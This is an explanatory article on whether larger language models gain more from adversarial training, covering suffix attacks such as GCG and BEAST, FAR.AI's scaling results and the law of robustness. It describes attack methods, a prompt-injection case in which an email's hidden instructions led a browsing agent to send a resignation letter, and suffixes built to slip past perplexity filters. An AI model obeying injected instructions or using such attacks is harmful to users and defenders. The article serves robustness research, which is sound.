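# Does parameter count make adversarial training work better in larger language models?

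## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for parameter count to improve it?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer searches for inputs that make the model err, labels them with the correct answer, and trains the model on them. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers, and companies now use it on language models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that the company retrained against malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. In one test, an email with hidden instructions led the agent to send a user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thinks such training makes the attacks much harder to carry out, but still advises against deploying a system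 in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

The benefit of adversarial training may depend on a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in it. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger language models gain more from adversarial training than smaller ones. Under a theorem known as the law of robustness, fitting noisy data smoothly requires a large number of parameters. The theorem might explain the experimental result, but checking this requires definitions of "gain more" and "smooth".

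### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely perceptible, computed changes to photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled a series of the altered photographs "ostrich". Random changes reduce accuracy far less. When they covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but much fainter changes computed for a particular network reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

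A calculation modeled on one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the difference. If a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, an attacker who can change each input by only 0.01 can choose every change to lower the total, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. Tiny changes can therefore have a large effect when there are enough inputs and every change is chosen to move the total in the same direction.

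### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make a model's average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done their worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

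$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker chooses the δ that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and training then adjusts θ to minimize the average of that loss over the data (the outer minimum).

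A small example shows how the two objectives can lead to different weights. The input is (2, 2), its correct label is "positive", and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.3. The model answers "positive" when its score, a weighted sum of the two numbers, is above zero. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)).

- Weights (4, −3) give a score of 2 and a loss of 0.13. The worst attack moves the input to (1.7, 2.3). The score drops to −0.1, the answer flips, and the loss rises to 0.74.
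- Weights (0.5, 0.25) give a score of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The worst attack moves the input to (1.7, 1.7), which leaves the score at 1.275 and the loss at 0.25.

If these were the only candidates, ordinary training would settle on the first pair and adversarial training on the second.

A developer can write down the worst attack on a weighted sum exactly, but has to search for the worst attack on a deep network, usually by taking small steps that each raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted such a search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that for images the search gets close to the worst that this kind of method can find. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who only approximates the inner maximum is minimising something lower than the true worst-case loss,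 so adversarial training comes with no guarantee.

Adversarial training can still help a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a handwritten-digit network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, so the improvement came from training on optimised attacks.

### Tokens, embeddings and suffix attacks

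An image is already a list of numbers, each of which an attacker can change slightly, but text must first be converted into numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector of real numbers for each token, called its embedding, and computes with these vectors. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of models whose embeddings range from 512 numbers per token in the smallest to 5,120 in the largest. To turn such a model into a classifier, a developer replaces its last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that scores labels such as "spam" and "not spam".

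A suffix attack appends a few optimised tokens to a prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legitimate email, an automated notice about a failed download, followed by unrelated words including "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological". Suffix attacks are useful for research because the added tokens don't change the correct label, so a spam email with ten stray tokens at the end is still spam.

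With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token suffixes, too many to try. Gradient-guided search calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to small changes in the embeddings, and uses it to guess which token swaps would strengthen the attack most. It tests some of those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

Adversarial training on text puts this search inside a loop. The developer attacks the current model, adds the attacked texts to the training data under their original labels, trains on a mixture of clean and attacked texts, and attacks again. The search takes a lot of computation because every step runs the model. Continuous adversarial training takes less. It perturbs the embeddings directly, producing vectors that need not correspond to any token. Related methods perturb the vectors in a later layer. Even there, *Efficient LLM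 Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of the computation.

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, which is the percentage of inputs a model gets wrong after an attack, out of those it got right before. If a classifier gets 480 of 500 emails right, and an attack flips 120 of those 480, the attack success rate is 25%. The 20 emails it got wrong from the start do not count. Howe and colleagues exclude such cases because the mistakes could as easily come from a lack of ability as from a lack of robustness. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, since small models often make more mistakes to begin with.

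Two attack success rates can be compared only if the attacks behind them are comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that published studies differ in what they count as a success and in how they combine repeated attempts. If each attempt on a prompt independently has a 10% chance of success, the same attack on the same model will have a success rate of 10% when one attempt is allowed and about 65% when any success in ten attempts counts.

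### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

The theorems about parameter count concern a property called smoothness, and measure it by the Lipschitz constant. This is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{distance}(x, x')$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and x'. A small L means a smooth function.

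For the same scores, a smaller L guarantees robustness to larger perturbations. Suppose a classifier produces a single score and answers "spam" when the score is positive. An email that scores 1 has a margin, or distance from the decision threshold, of 1, so an attacker has to lower the score by at least 1 to flip the answer. A perturbation of size r can move the score by at most L × r, so no perturbation smaller than 1/L can flip it. This guaranteed radius is 0.1 when L = 10 and 2 when L = 0.5. With several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by a constant factor, which Brau and colleagues give as √2 for Euclidean distance.

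The two-input example fits this pattern. If distance means the largest change to any single input, the weights (4, −3) have a Lipschitz constant of 7. Their margin of 2 guarantees safety against changes up to 2/7, or about 0.29, and an attack of size 0.3 succeeded. The weights (0.5, 0.25) have a constant of 0.75 and a margin of 1.5, which guarantees safety up to 2. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so doubling every weight doesn't change it, because both double together.

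For deep networks the guarantee is often loose. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to compute safe radii for large networks, but the constant is hard to determine precisely. A bound that takes little compute is the product of the layers' constants, but twenty layers with a constant of 2 each already give a bound above one million, and the true value may be far lower. A small constant with a decent margin is sufficient for robustness, but a function with a large constant can also be robust on the inputs that matter if it is steep only where no real input falls.

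### Four meanings of "gains more"

Suppose a developer adversarially trains two models, one with 100 million parameters and one with 1 billion, using 4,000 attacked texts of 500 tokens each. All results in this table are invented.

| Measure | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Which gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at the start | 90% | 40% | – |
| Final attack success rate | 20% | 5% | Larger model |
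| Drop from the starting point | 70 points | 35 points | Smaller model |
| Attacked texts needed to reach 20% | 4,000 | 1,000 | Larger model |
| Computation needed to reach 20% | 1.2 × 10^15 operations | 3 × 10^15 operations | Smaller model |

The larger model ends up safer, but it was already 50 points ahead before adversarial training began, and its lead shrinks to 15 points by the end. Its rate also drops by less, 35 points against 70, partly because a rate that starts at 40% cannot fall by 70 points. In proportional terms, however, the larger model improves more, by a factor of 8 against 4.5. The final rate also depends on when training stops. Howe and colleagues conceded in 2024 that they would have to train small models for many more rounds to show that these cannot catch up on an equal computing budget.

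The last two rows of the table separate sample efficiency from compute efficiency. A common approximation puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model ten times the size uses ten times as much computation per text. In the invented example, the larger model needs a quarter of the texts but two and a half times as much computation to train. The table excludes the search for attacks, which also takes more computation with a larger model because every step runs the model.

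The right measure for a developer depends on which resource is scarce. Sample efficiency matters most when people write the attacks by hand, because examples are then in short supply. If software generates the attacks, the cost of computing matters most. A higher parameter count can therefore help a developer who relies on handwritten attacks without helping one who generates them automatically.

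### The causal question

If larger models do gain more in one of these senses, that would be a correlation between size and benefit, and many other things change with size. Pythia is about as controlled a model family as researchers have, since Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. But from the 70-million-parameter model to the 12-billion one, the number of layers rises from 6 to 36 and the width from 512 to 5,120, while the peak learning rate falls to about an eighth. Depth and width do not always increase together, since between the 410-million and 1-billion models the width doubles while the number of layers falls from 24 to 16. Pretraining computation also rises in proportion to parameter count, because every model processes the same number of tokens. The amount of adversarial training can differ too. In their 2025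 study, Howe and colleagues gave their largest model 5 rounds and their smallest 60.

Parameter count improves adversarial training, in the causal sense, if adding parameters makes the training work better while everything that usually changes with parameter count stays fixed. No experiment can test this exactly, because adding parameters also makes a network deeper or wider. A researcher can approximate the test by choosing one way of adding parameters, such as widening every layer, and holding constant the pretraining data, the number of attacked examples and the strength of the attacks.

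Larger models usually predict text better after the same pretraining, and this general skill at language might be what lets them learn quickly from attacked examples. Parameter count would then be a cause, but only through skill, and a smaller model that reached the same skill through longer pretraining should gain just as much. If parameters matter because a smooth fit requires them, the smaller model should gain less even when its skill is equal. Comparing models that match in skill but differ in parameter count could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

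## Do larger language models gain more from adversarial training?

Most of the evidence comes from one project at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the project's conclusion has changed. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) reported that larger models become robust faster than smaller ones and end up more robust. In a February 2025 revision, they still said that larger models benefit more. In the final version of June 2025, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote instead that models of different sizes "benefit proportionally".

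In the final version, the larger models still need fewer attacked examples to reach a given attack success rate, but more computation. They also often start out more robust. It is much less clear whether they learn faster from the training itself, and the answer depends on how one measures the amount of training.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues mainly tested the Pythia models. They replaced each model's last layer with a two-way classifier, which left between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The smallest model lost almost half of its original 14 million. For the final version of the paper, they added Qwen2.5, a more capable family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is closer to what companies deploy, but the comparison is less controlled because its developers have not released the 18 trillion tokens of training data and put the models through several further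 stages of training.

Six of the tasks have two possible answers, so a mistake is easy to recognise. In four, a model decides whether an email is spam, whether an IMDB film review is positive, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. In the other two, called Helpful and Harmless, it reads two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the one where the assistant behaved better.

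Before any attack, even the smallest Pythia model does well on the easy tasks. It classifies 98.0% of emails and 86.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with 99.0% and 95.5% for the largest. On Helpful, both models reach only 60.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of the correct answers on that task are probably close to guesses, which an attacker can easily overturn, so the attack success rate there is a poor measure of robustness.

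A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies. Only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the requests before the attack, so Howe and colleagues concentrated on classifiers, which they could compare across three orders of magnitude in size.

They used three attacks, all of which append tokens to the text:

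- RandomToken draws ten tokens at random, and keeps drawing until the model errs or the budget runs out.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a gradient-guided search of the kind described in the previous section. In the final version it tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step and builds a separate ten-token suffix for each text.
- BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, needs no access to the model's gradients. It builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step it keeps the seven most damaging candidates and extends each with seven next tokens sampled from a small language model.

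BEAST suffixes look less like gibberish because a language model proposes the tokens, and this makes them harder to filter out. Howe and colleagues checked 21 attacked texts with a filter that detects passages to which a language model assigns low probability. The attack had raised the peak improbability in only two of them.

### Size without adversarial training

Size alone does not reliably protect a model from attack. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further for a task) on ordinary examples only, then attacked them, and found that the effect of size varied by task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no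 visible difference.

The Qwen2.5 results are also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on Harmless, but not on spam. Differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also contributed, since larger models had generated much of it. They set the attack strength separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the results can show trends within a task but can't be used to compare levels between tasks.

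Chance also has a large influence. Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the random seed, or choosing between nearly identical pretraining checkpoints, could matter more than doubling the model's size and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Earlier results for undefended or lightly defended models are also mixed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were generally harder for people to attack, though it compared only three sizes. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks which fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models.

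### The 2024 experiment

The trend looked much clearer once adversarial training began. Howe and colleagues first trained six Pythia models, from 7.6 to 909 million parameters, each for one pass through 2,000 ordinary examples. In each round of adversarial training, they then ran ten steps of GCG and added 200 attacked texts to the training set. They did ten rounds at first and later thirty, with three random seeds for each size.

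On both spam and film reviews, attack success rates fell in fewer rounds for the larger models. After thirty rounds the rates had levelled off, and they were lower for the larger models. Results with RandomToken were similar. However, Howe and colleagues found no simple formula relating model size to attack success rate, whereas smooth power laws relate a language model's size to how well it predicts text.

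Even in this experiment, a smaller model could be the better buy. The model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than the one with 44.7 million after four. To compare the costs, Howe and colleagues multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training updates. Eight rounds take 2,900 updates and four rounds take 1,250, which gives

$$17.6 \times 2{,}900 = 51{,}040 \quad\text{against}\quad 44.7 \times 1{,}250 = 55{,}875$$

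million parameter updates. The smaller model was therefore about 9% cheaper to train. This count leaves out the search for attacks, but including it would probably favour the smaller model further. If every round attacks the same number of texts, the search costs are in the ratio of 8 × 17.6 to 4 × 44.7, or 141 to 179.

The larger models' lead calls for some caution, because the small models may still have been learning to recognise spam during training meant to teach them to resist attacks. Small models tend to need more examples to learn a task, and one pass through 2,000 examples is only 250 updates at the batch size of eight used in that calculation.

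### The 2025 experiment

Howe and colleagues redesigned the procedure for the final version. They first fine-tuned every model for three passes through 20,000 ordinary examples. In each round of adversarial training, they then added 200 new attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 texts. Of these, 200 came from the pool in the first round, and 800 did from the fourth round on. Once the pool held more than 800 texts, they sampled recent attacks and those on which the model's loss was high more often.

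Howe and colleagues also strengthened the attacks during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working. They ran GCG for about eight steps at the start and 64 at the end. They trained smaller models for more rounds, up to 60, to make the total computation more similar across model sizes.

| | July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes in the main adversarial training results | Pythia, 7.6 to 909 million | Pythia, 7.6 million to 6.7 billion; Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion |
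| Ordinary training before the first attack | 2,000 examples, one pass | 20,000 examples, three passes |
| Rounds of adversarial training | 10 or 30 at every size | From 5 (largest) to 60 (smallest) |
| Texts in each round | 2,000 clean, plus 200 more attacked texts every round | 1,000, of which up to 80% attacked |
| GCG steps in the training attack | 10 | 8, rising to 64 |
| Reported effect of size | Larger models learn faster and end more robust | All sizes benefit proportionally |

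Adversarial training made the small models far more robust. By the end of training, the attack success rate was below 5% at every size. The larger models kept their initial lead but did not extend it. Howe and colleagues report that, within each family, all models improve at comparable rates from their starting robustness.

This removes much of the support for the 2024 claim that small models level off at a worse rate and stay there. They levelled off under a recipe with little ordinary training and weak attacks, and a different recipe brought them below 5%. Howe and colleagues changed the amount of ordinary training, the mixture of texts, the strength of the attacks and the number of rounds at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

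### Proportional to what?

"Proportionally" means relative to pretraining computation. Howe and colleagues measure adversarial training as a fraction of that computation, so a small model and a large one count as having had the same amount if each was adversarially trained with, for example, 0.1% of the computation used to pretrain it.

Within Pythia, this way of measuring removes model size from the comparison altogether. Pretraining a model with N parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about

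$$6 \times N \times 300 \text{ billion} = 1.8 \times 10^{12} \times N$$

operations. The computation for adversarial training is also proportional to N. If adversarial training takes as much work as training on T tokens, the fraction is

$$\frac{6 \times N \times T}{6 \times N \times 300 \text{ billion}} = \frac{T}{300 \text{ billion}}$$

and N cancels. For every Pythia model, then, 0.1% of pretraining computation means the equivalent of 300 million tokens. In absolute terms this is about 1.4 × 10^16 operations for the smallest model and 1.2 × 10^19 for the one with 6.7 billion parameters, almost 900 times as many.

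The claim that all sizes benefit proportionally therefore applies to models that have processed the same amount of text, including text processed during the search for attacks. Models given the same amount of compute would not necessarily improve equally, because the smaller model would get many times more training.

The cancellation is less exact for Qwen2.5 because the models were not all pretrained on the same amount of data. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion. An equal fraction of pretraining therefore gives the smallest model about 1.7 times as much adversarial training as the larger ones.

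The comparison also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Howe and colleagues plot the attack success rate on a logit scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios of odds. Suppose a small model starts at 90% (odds of 9 to 1), a large one starts at 40% (odds of about 0.67 to 1), and adversarial training divides both models' odds by 20. The two models have then improved equally on the logit scale.

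| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 90% | 40% |
| Rate after training | 31% | 3.2% |
| Fall in percentage points | 59 | 37 |
| Rate before ÷ rate after | 2.9 | 12.4 |

As in the previous section's example, the smaller model has gained more in percentage points and the larger one more in proportion to its starting rate, but the odds have fallen by the same factor for both. The larger model also reaches any fixed target first. To get to 5%, its odds have to fall by a factor of about 13, compared with 171 for the smaller model.

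In the conclusion of the final version, Howe and colleagues still state that adversarial training grows more effective with size, which can be consistent with "benefit proportionally". A larger model reaches a target after fewer attacked examples and often copes better with kinds of attack it has not seen. But its odds of being fooled do not fall noticeably faster than a smaller model's when both process the same amount of text. The stronger 2024 claim included a faster fall and a better final level, which the later results do not support in general.

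### Fewer examples, more computation

In the final version of their paper, Howe and colleagues report that larger models are more sample efficient but less compute efficient in adversarial training. Larger models need fewer rounds, each with 1,000 texts, to bring down the attack success rate, but they need more operations to do so. Both Pythia and Qwen2.5 show this pattern.

Part of the advantage in sample efficiency, however, comes from the way the experiment scheduled the attacks. According to Howe and colleagues, the number of GCG steps in round r of a planned R rounds was

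$$8 + \frac{r}{R} \times 56$$

The largest Pythia model had five rounds of adversarial training and the smallest had sixty. As a result, the round-five search for attacks ran for 64 steps against the largest model and about 13 against the smallest. Over the first five rounds, the steps totalled 208 for the largest model and 54 for the smallest, which did not reach 208 until its fourteenth round. At any given round, then, a larger model had usually trained on more strongly optimised attacks.

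This helps reconcile the graphs in which Howe and colleagues plotted the same training runs against rounds and against the fraction of pretraining computation. Since model size cancels out of the fraction for Pythia, the two horizontal axes differ only in how much training each round contained. If the sizes improve at comparable rates along one axis and at different rates along the other, the schedule must be the cause. Another part of the larger models' lead comes from their better starting point, which means they need less improvement.

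The 2024 experiment did not have this problem, because every model trained on ten-step attacks in every round. Despite its other weaknesses, it is therefore the better evidence that larger models learn more from each attacked example. A cleaner test would combine the two designs by first giving models of every size thorough ordinary training, then training them all on equally strong attacks.

Compute efficiency depends mainly on the search for attacks, which uses almost all of the computation. In the final version, one round of training passes 1,000 texts forwards and backwards through the model, which takes about as much compute as 3,000 forward passes. If the search covers 200 texts with 128 candidates per step, it takes 204,800 forward passes for eight steps and about 1.6 million for 64 steps. A more efficient search could reduce the total compute considerably, but each pass would still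 take more compute in a larger model.

For a developer with a fixed computing budget, these results favour a smaller model, provided it is already accurate enough at the task. The attack success rate does not measure that accuracy, because it leaves out texts that the model got wrong before the attack. Suppose that adversarial training brings both the smallest and the largest Pythia model to an attack success rate of 5% on film reviews without changing their accuracy on ordinary ones. The smallest would then classify about 82% of reviews correctly under attack (0.861 × 0.95) and the largest about 91%, so the largest would make about half as many mistakes despite having the same attack success rate.

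Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it. In an intermediate version of the study, they concluded that adversarial training uses computation much more efficiently than increasing model size alone.

### Attacks the models have not met

Developers rarely know which attack their model will face, so robustness that transfers to new attacks is more valuable than robustness to the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues changed the attack in several ways, and the effect of model size varied with the type of change.

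The mildest change to the attack between training and testing is a longer search with the same method. In 2024 Howe and colleagues trained models against ten-step GCG attacks and tested them against thirty-step ones. On film reviews, the attack success rate for smaller models levelled off at around 50% after ten rounds of adversarial training. Larger models reached 50% after three rounds and ended below 20%. The gap was narrower on spam, where the smaller models also got below 30%.

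This is some of the best evidence that larger models learn faster from adversarial training, because it is hard to explain by larger models starting out more robust. Without adversarial training, the thirty-step attack succeeded against the models about 100% of the time. Some models may still have been closer to resisting the attack than others, but a success rate near 100% would hide that difference.

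The equivalent test in the final version gave a different result. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks of up to 64 steps and tested them on 128-step attacks, and all sizes improved at a similar rate. The larger Pythia models kept their initial advantage, while the Qwen2.5 models differed less by size.

The results for a change of attack method reversed. In 2024 Howe and colleagues trained models on RandomToken and tested them on ten-step GCG. The attack success rate fell below 25% after four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for the best smaller model. They suggested that this kind of transfer might emerge only above a certain size, as some other abilities of language models appear to. They also suggested that it might occur because larger models learn an abstract rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look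 suspicious.

In later experiments, Howe and colleagues tested on 128 steps of GCG instead of ten, and the apparent threshold disappeared. Smaller models now gained more from training on random tokens than larger ones did. Neither group gained much, and across spam and film reviews only one model got below 50%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues to spot an attack, so seeing many odd suffixes already helps them, whereas larger models need to train on more sophisticated attacks. A simpler possibility is that the larger models had less room to improve because they started out more robust. Either way, the 2024 threshold at 100 million parameters seems to have depended on a weak test, and it is not good evidence for a general effect of size.

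The evidence that size helps is more convincing when the attacker moves the tokens. A model trained only on suffixes might learn only to ignore the end of the text. To check this, Howe and colleagues inserted the ten optimised tokens 90% of the way through the text. In the intermediate version, larger Pythia models became steadily more robust to this attack as they trained on suffixes. The smallest model stopped improving on spam, and on film reviews the smallest got worse.

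How large a model must be for its robustness to carry over to the new position depends on the task. In the final version, even the smallest models managed this on spam. On Harmless, a much harder task, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not, although Pythia models of about that size did on spam. This fits the idea that a model needs more ability than the task itself requires, but other differences between the tasks could also explain it.

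### Attackers and defenders

Attackers can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate rises smoothly with the number of search steps, both for undefended models and for adversarially trained ones. They therefore asked how much more compute an attacker needs when the developer uses more for adversarial training.

The study measured the computation needed to reach an attack success rate of 2% on a single text, and plotted it against the computation used for the defence, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 means that when the developer doubles their computation, the attacker also has to double theirs to keep the same success rate. A slope of 0.5 means that when the developer uses 100 times as much, the attacker needs only 10 times as much.

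In the final version, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gain an advantage when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. The results were slightly better for defenders in the intermediate version, which used a 5% target. There, Howe and colleagues found that attackers had an advantage on film reviews, but that the two sides were roughly even on spam for the smaller models.

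In the final version, the whole curve also moves up and to the left as models grow, so an attacker needs more computation to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. Attackers need more search steps, not just more computation to run a larger model, because these amounts are fractions of pretraining computation and model size cancels out within Pythia. From this trend, Howe and colleagues infer that sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

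A short calculation shows what such an advantage would amount to. Let D be the computation spent on defence and A the computation needed for a successful attack, both as fractions of pretraining. A straight line on the logarithmic plot corresponds to

$$A = c \times D^{s}$$

where s is the slope and c sets the height of the line. When s is below 1, attacking costs more than defending only as long as D is smaller than

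$$c^{\,1/(1-s)}$$

A larger model has a higher c, which raises this limit. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling c quadruples the limit. But a developer who goes beyond the limit again uses more compute than the attacker. To remove the limit, larger models would have to raise the slope to at least 1. In the intermediate results, size had little effect on the slope for film reviews and may have lowered it for spam.

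These comparisons also set the one-time cost of adversarial training, which covers every text, against the cost of attacking a single text. An attacker who builds a separate suffix for each text pays that cost every time. The absolute cost matters too. Howe and colleagues point out that a hundredfold increase has very different consequences for an attack that originally cost one cent than for one that cost $10,000.

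## What does the law of robustness prove about parameters and smoothness?

The models in Howe and colleagues' experiments differ in many ways besides size, so the experiments cannot show whether the extra parameters themselves make a model more robust. The main theoretical reason to think they do is the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting n noisy data points smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. Fitting them without requiring smoothness takes only about n. The theorem applies to any function that fits the data, whether or not adversarial training produced it.

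### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture about small networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, and the network adds up the results. The data are n random points on a sphere of radius 1, and a coin flip labels each point +1 or −1. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every network that fits all n labels has

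$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

where Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant and c is a fixed number.

Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons are enough to memorise the labels. If the conjecture holds, a network that small has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, and a smooth network needs about n neurons, d times as many. That number is also sufficient. For each data point x_i with label y_i, one can add a neuron that computes

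$$10\,y_i \cdot \max(0,\; x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$$

This equals y_i at x_i and is zero outside a small cap of the sphere around x_i. In high dimensions the caps of different data points don't overlap, so the network fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of about 10.

Bubeck and colleagues proved some special cases, including the one where n is close to d. They also trained small networks on random labels and found that the steepest slope they could detect rose roughly in proportion to √(n/k). *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it without that restriction for the most common kinds of neuron, up to a logarithmic factor.

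Bubeck and Sellke generalised the conjecture by counting parameters instead of neurons. A neuron with d inputs has about d parameters, so a two-layer network has p ≈ kd of them, and √(n/k) becomes √(nd/p). In that form, the bound can be stated for networks of any depth and for models that are not neural networks.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns n independent data points, each with an input x_i in d dimensions and a label y_i between −1 and 1. It has three assumptions:

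1. The model has p real parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes the model's outputs only a little.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
3. The labels contain noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs.

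Then, with high probability over the data, the following holds for every setting of the parameters at once:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors". A model whose training error is ε below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about ε√(nd/p).

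The assumption about parameters limits how much information a single weight can store. Without it, a model could in principle store all n labels in one weight, because a real number has infinitely many digits. Bubeck and Sellke show that the assumption is necessary by constructing three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. The assumption restricts little in practice, because computers store weights with finite precision. A model with p parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32p), or about e^(22p), different functions, and the proof needs only a bound of this kind on the number of functions.

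Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Formally, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L has to satisfy

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathrm{mean}(f)| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for every t, where c is a constant and the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.2 or more on at most four inputs in a billion. With L = 10 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality doesn't restrict the function at all. The factor d in the law comes from this exponent.

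Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry when suitably scaled. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that a distribution with independent Laplace coordinates, which have heavier tails than Gaussian ones, does not, but proves a similar law for it under an extra condition. Real data often form clusters, and a smooth function can take one value on pictures of the digit 3 and another on pictures of the digit 8. The theorem covers such data as a mixture with one component per cluster, provided there are far fewer clusters than data points.

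Label noise rules out the easy case where the labels exactly follow a simple smooth function. If the labels were an exact linear function of the input, a model with d + 1 parameters could fit any number of them smoothly. Suppose instead that each label is +1 or −1 and has a 10% chance of being flipped. Where the correct label is +1, the average label is 0.8, and predicting 0.8 gives a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. No function of the input can do better on average over new data, so σ² is 0.36. A model with a training error of 0.06 is 0.30 below this noise level, so it must have memorised some of the flips.

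Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise. A small smooth function that fits the data may well exist in that case, so proving these versions would require analyzing whether learning algorithms find it.

### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose again that the labels are coin flips, and choose one function before drawing any data. If the function equals +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, it matches each label with probability 1/2 and all n labels with probability 2^(−n).

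A smooth function has a much smaller chance. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, and by isoperimetry it takes that value on only a tiny share of inputs, at most about exp(−d/L²) if one ignores constants. About half of the data points carry the corresponding label, and every one of them would have to land in this tiny region. Since the points are independent, the probability of fitting them all is at most about

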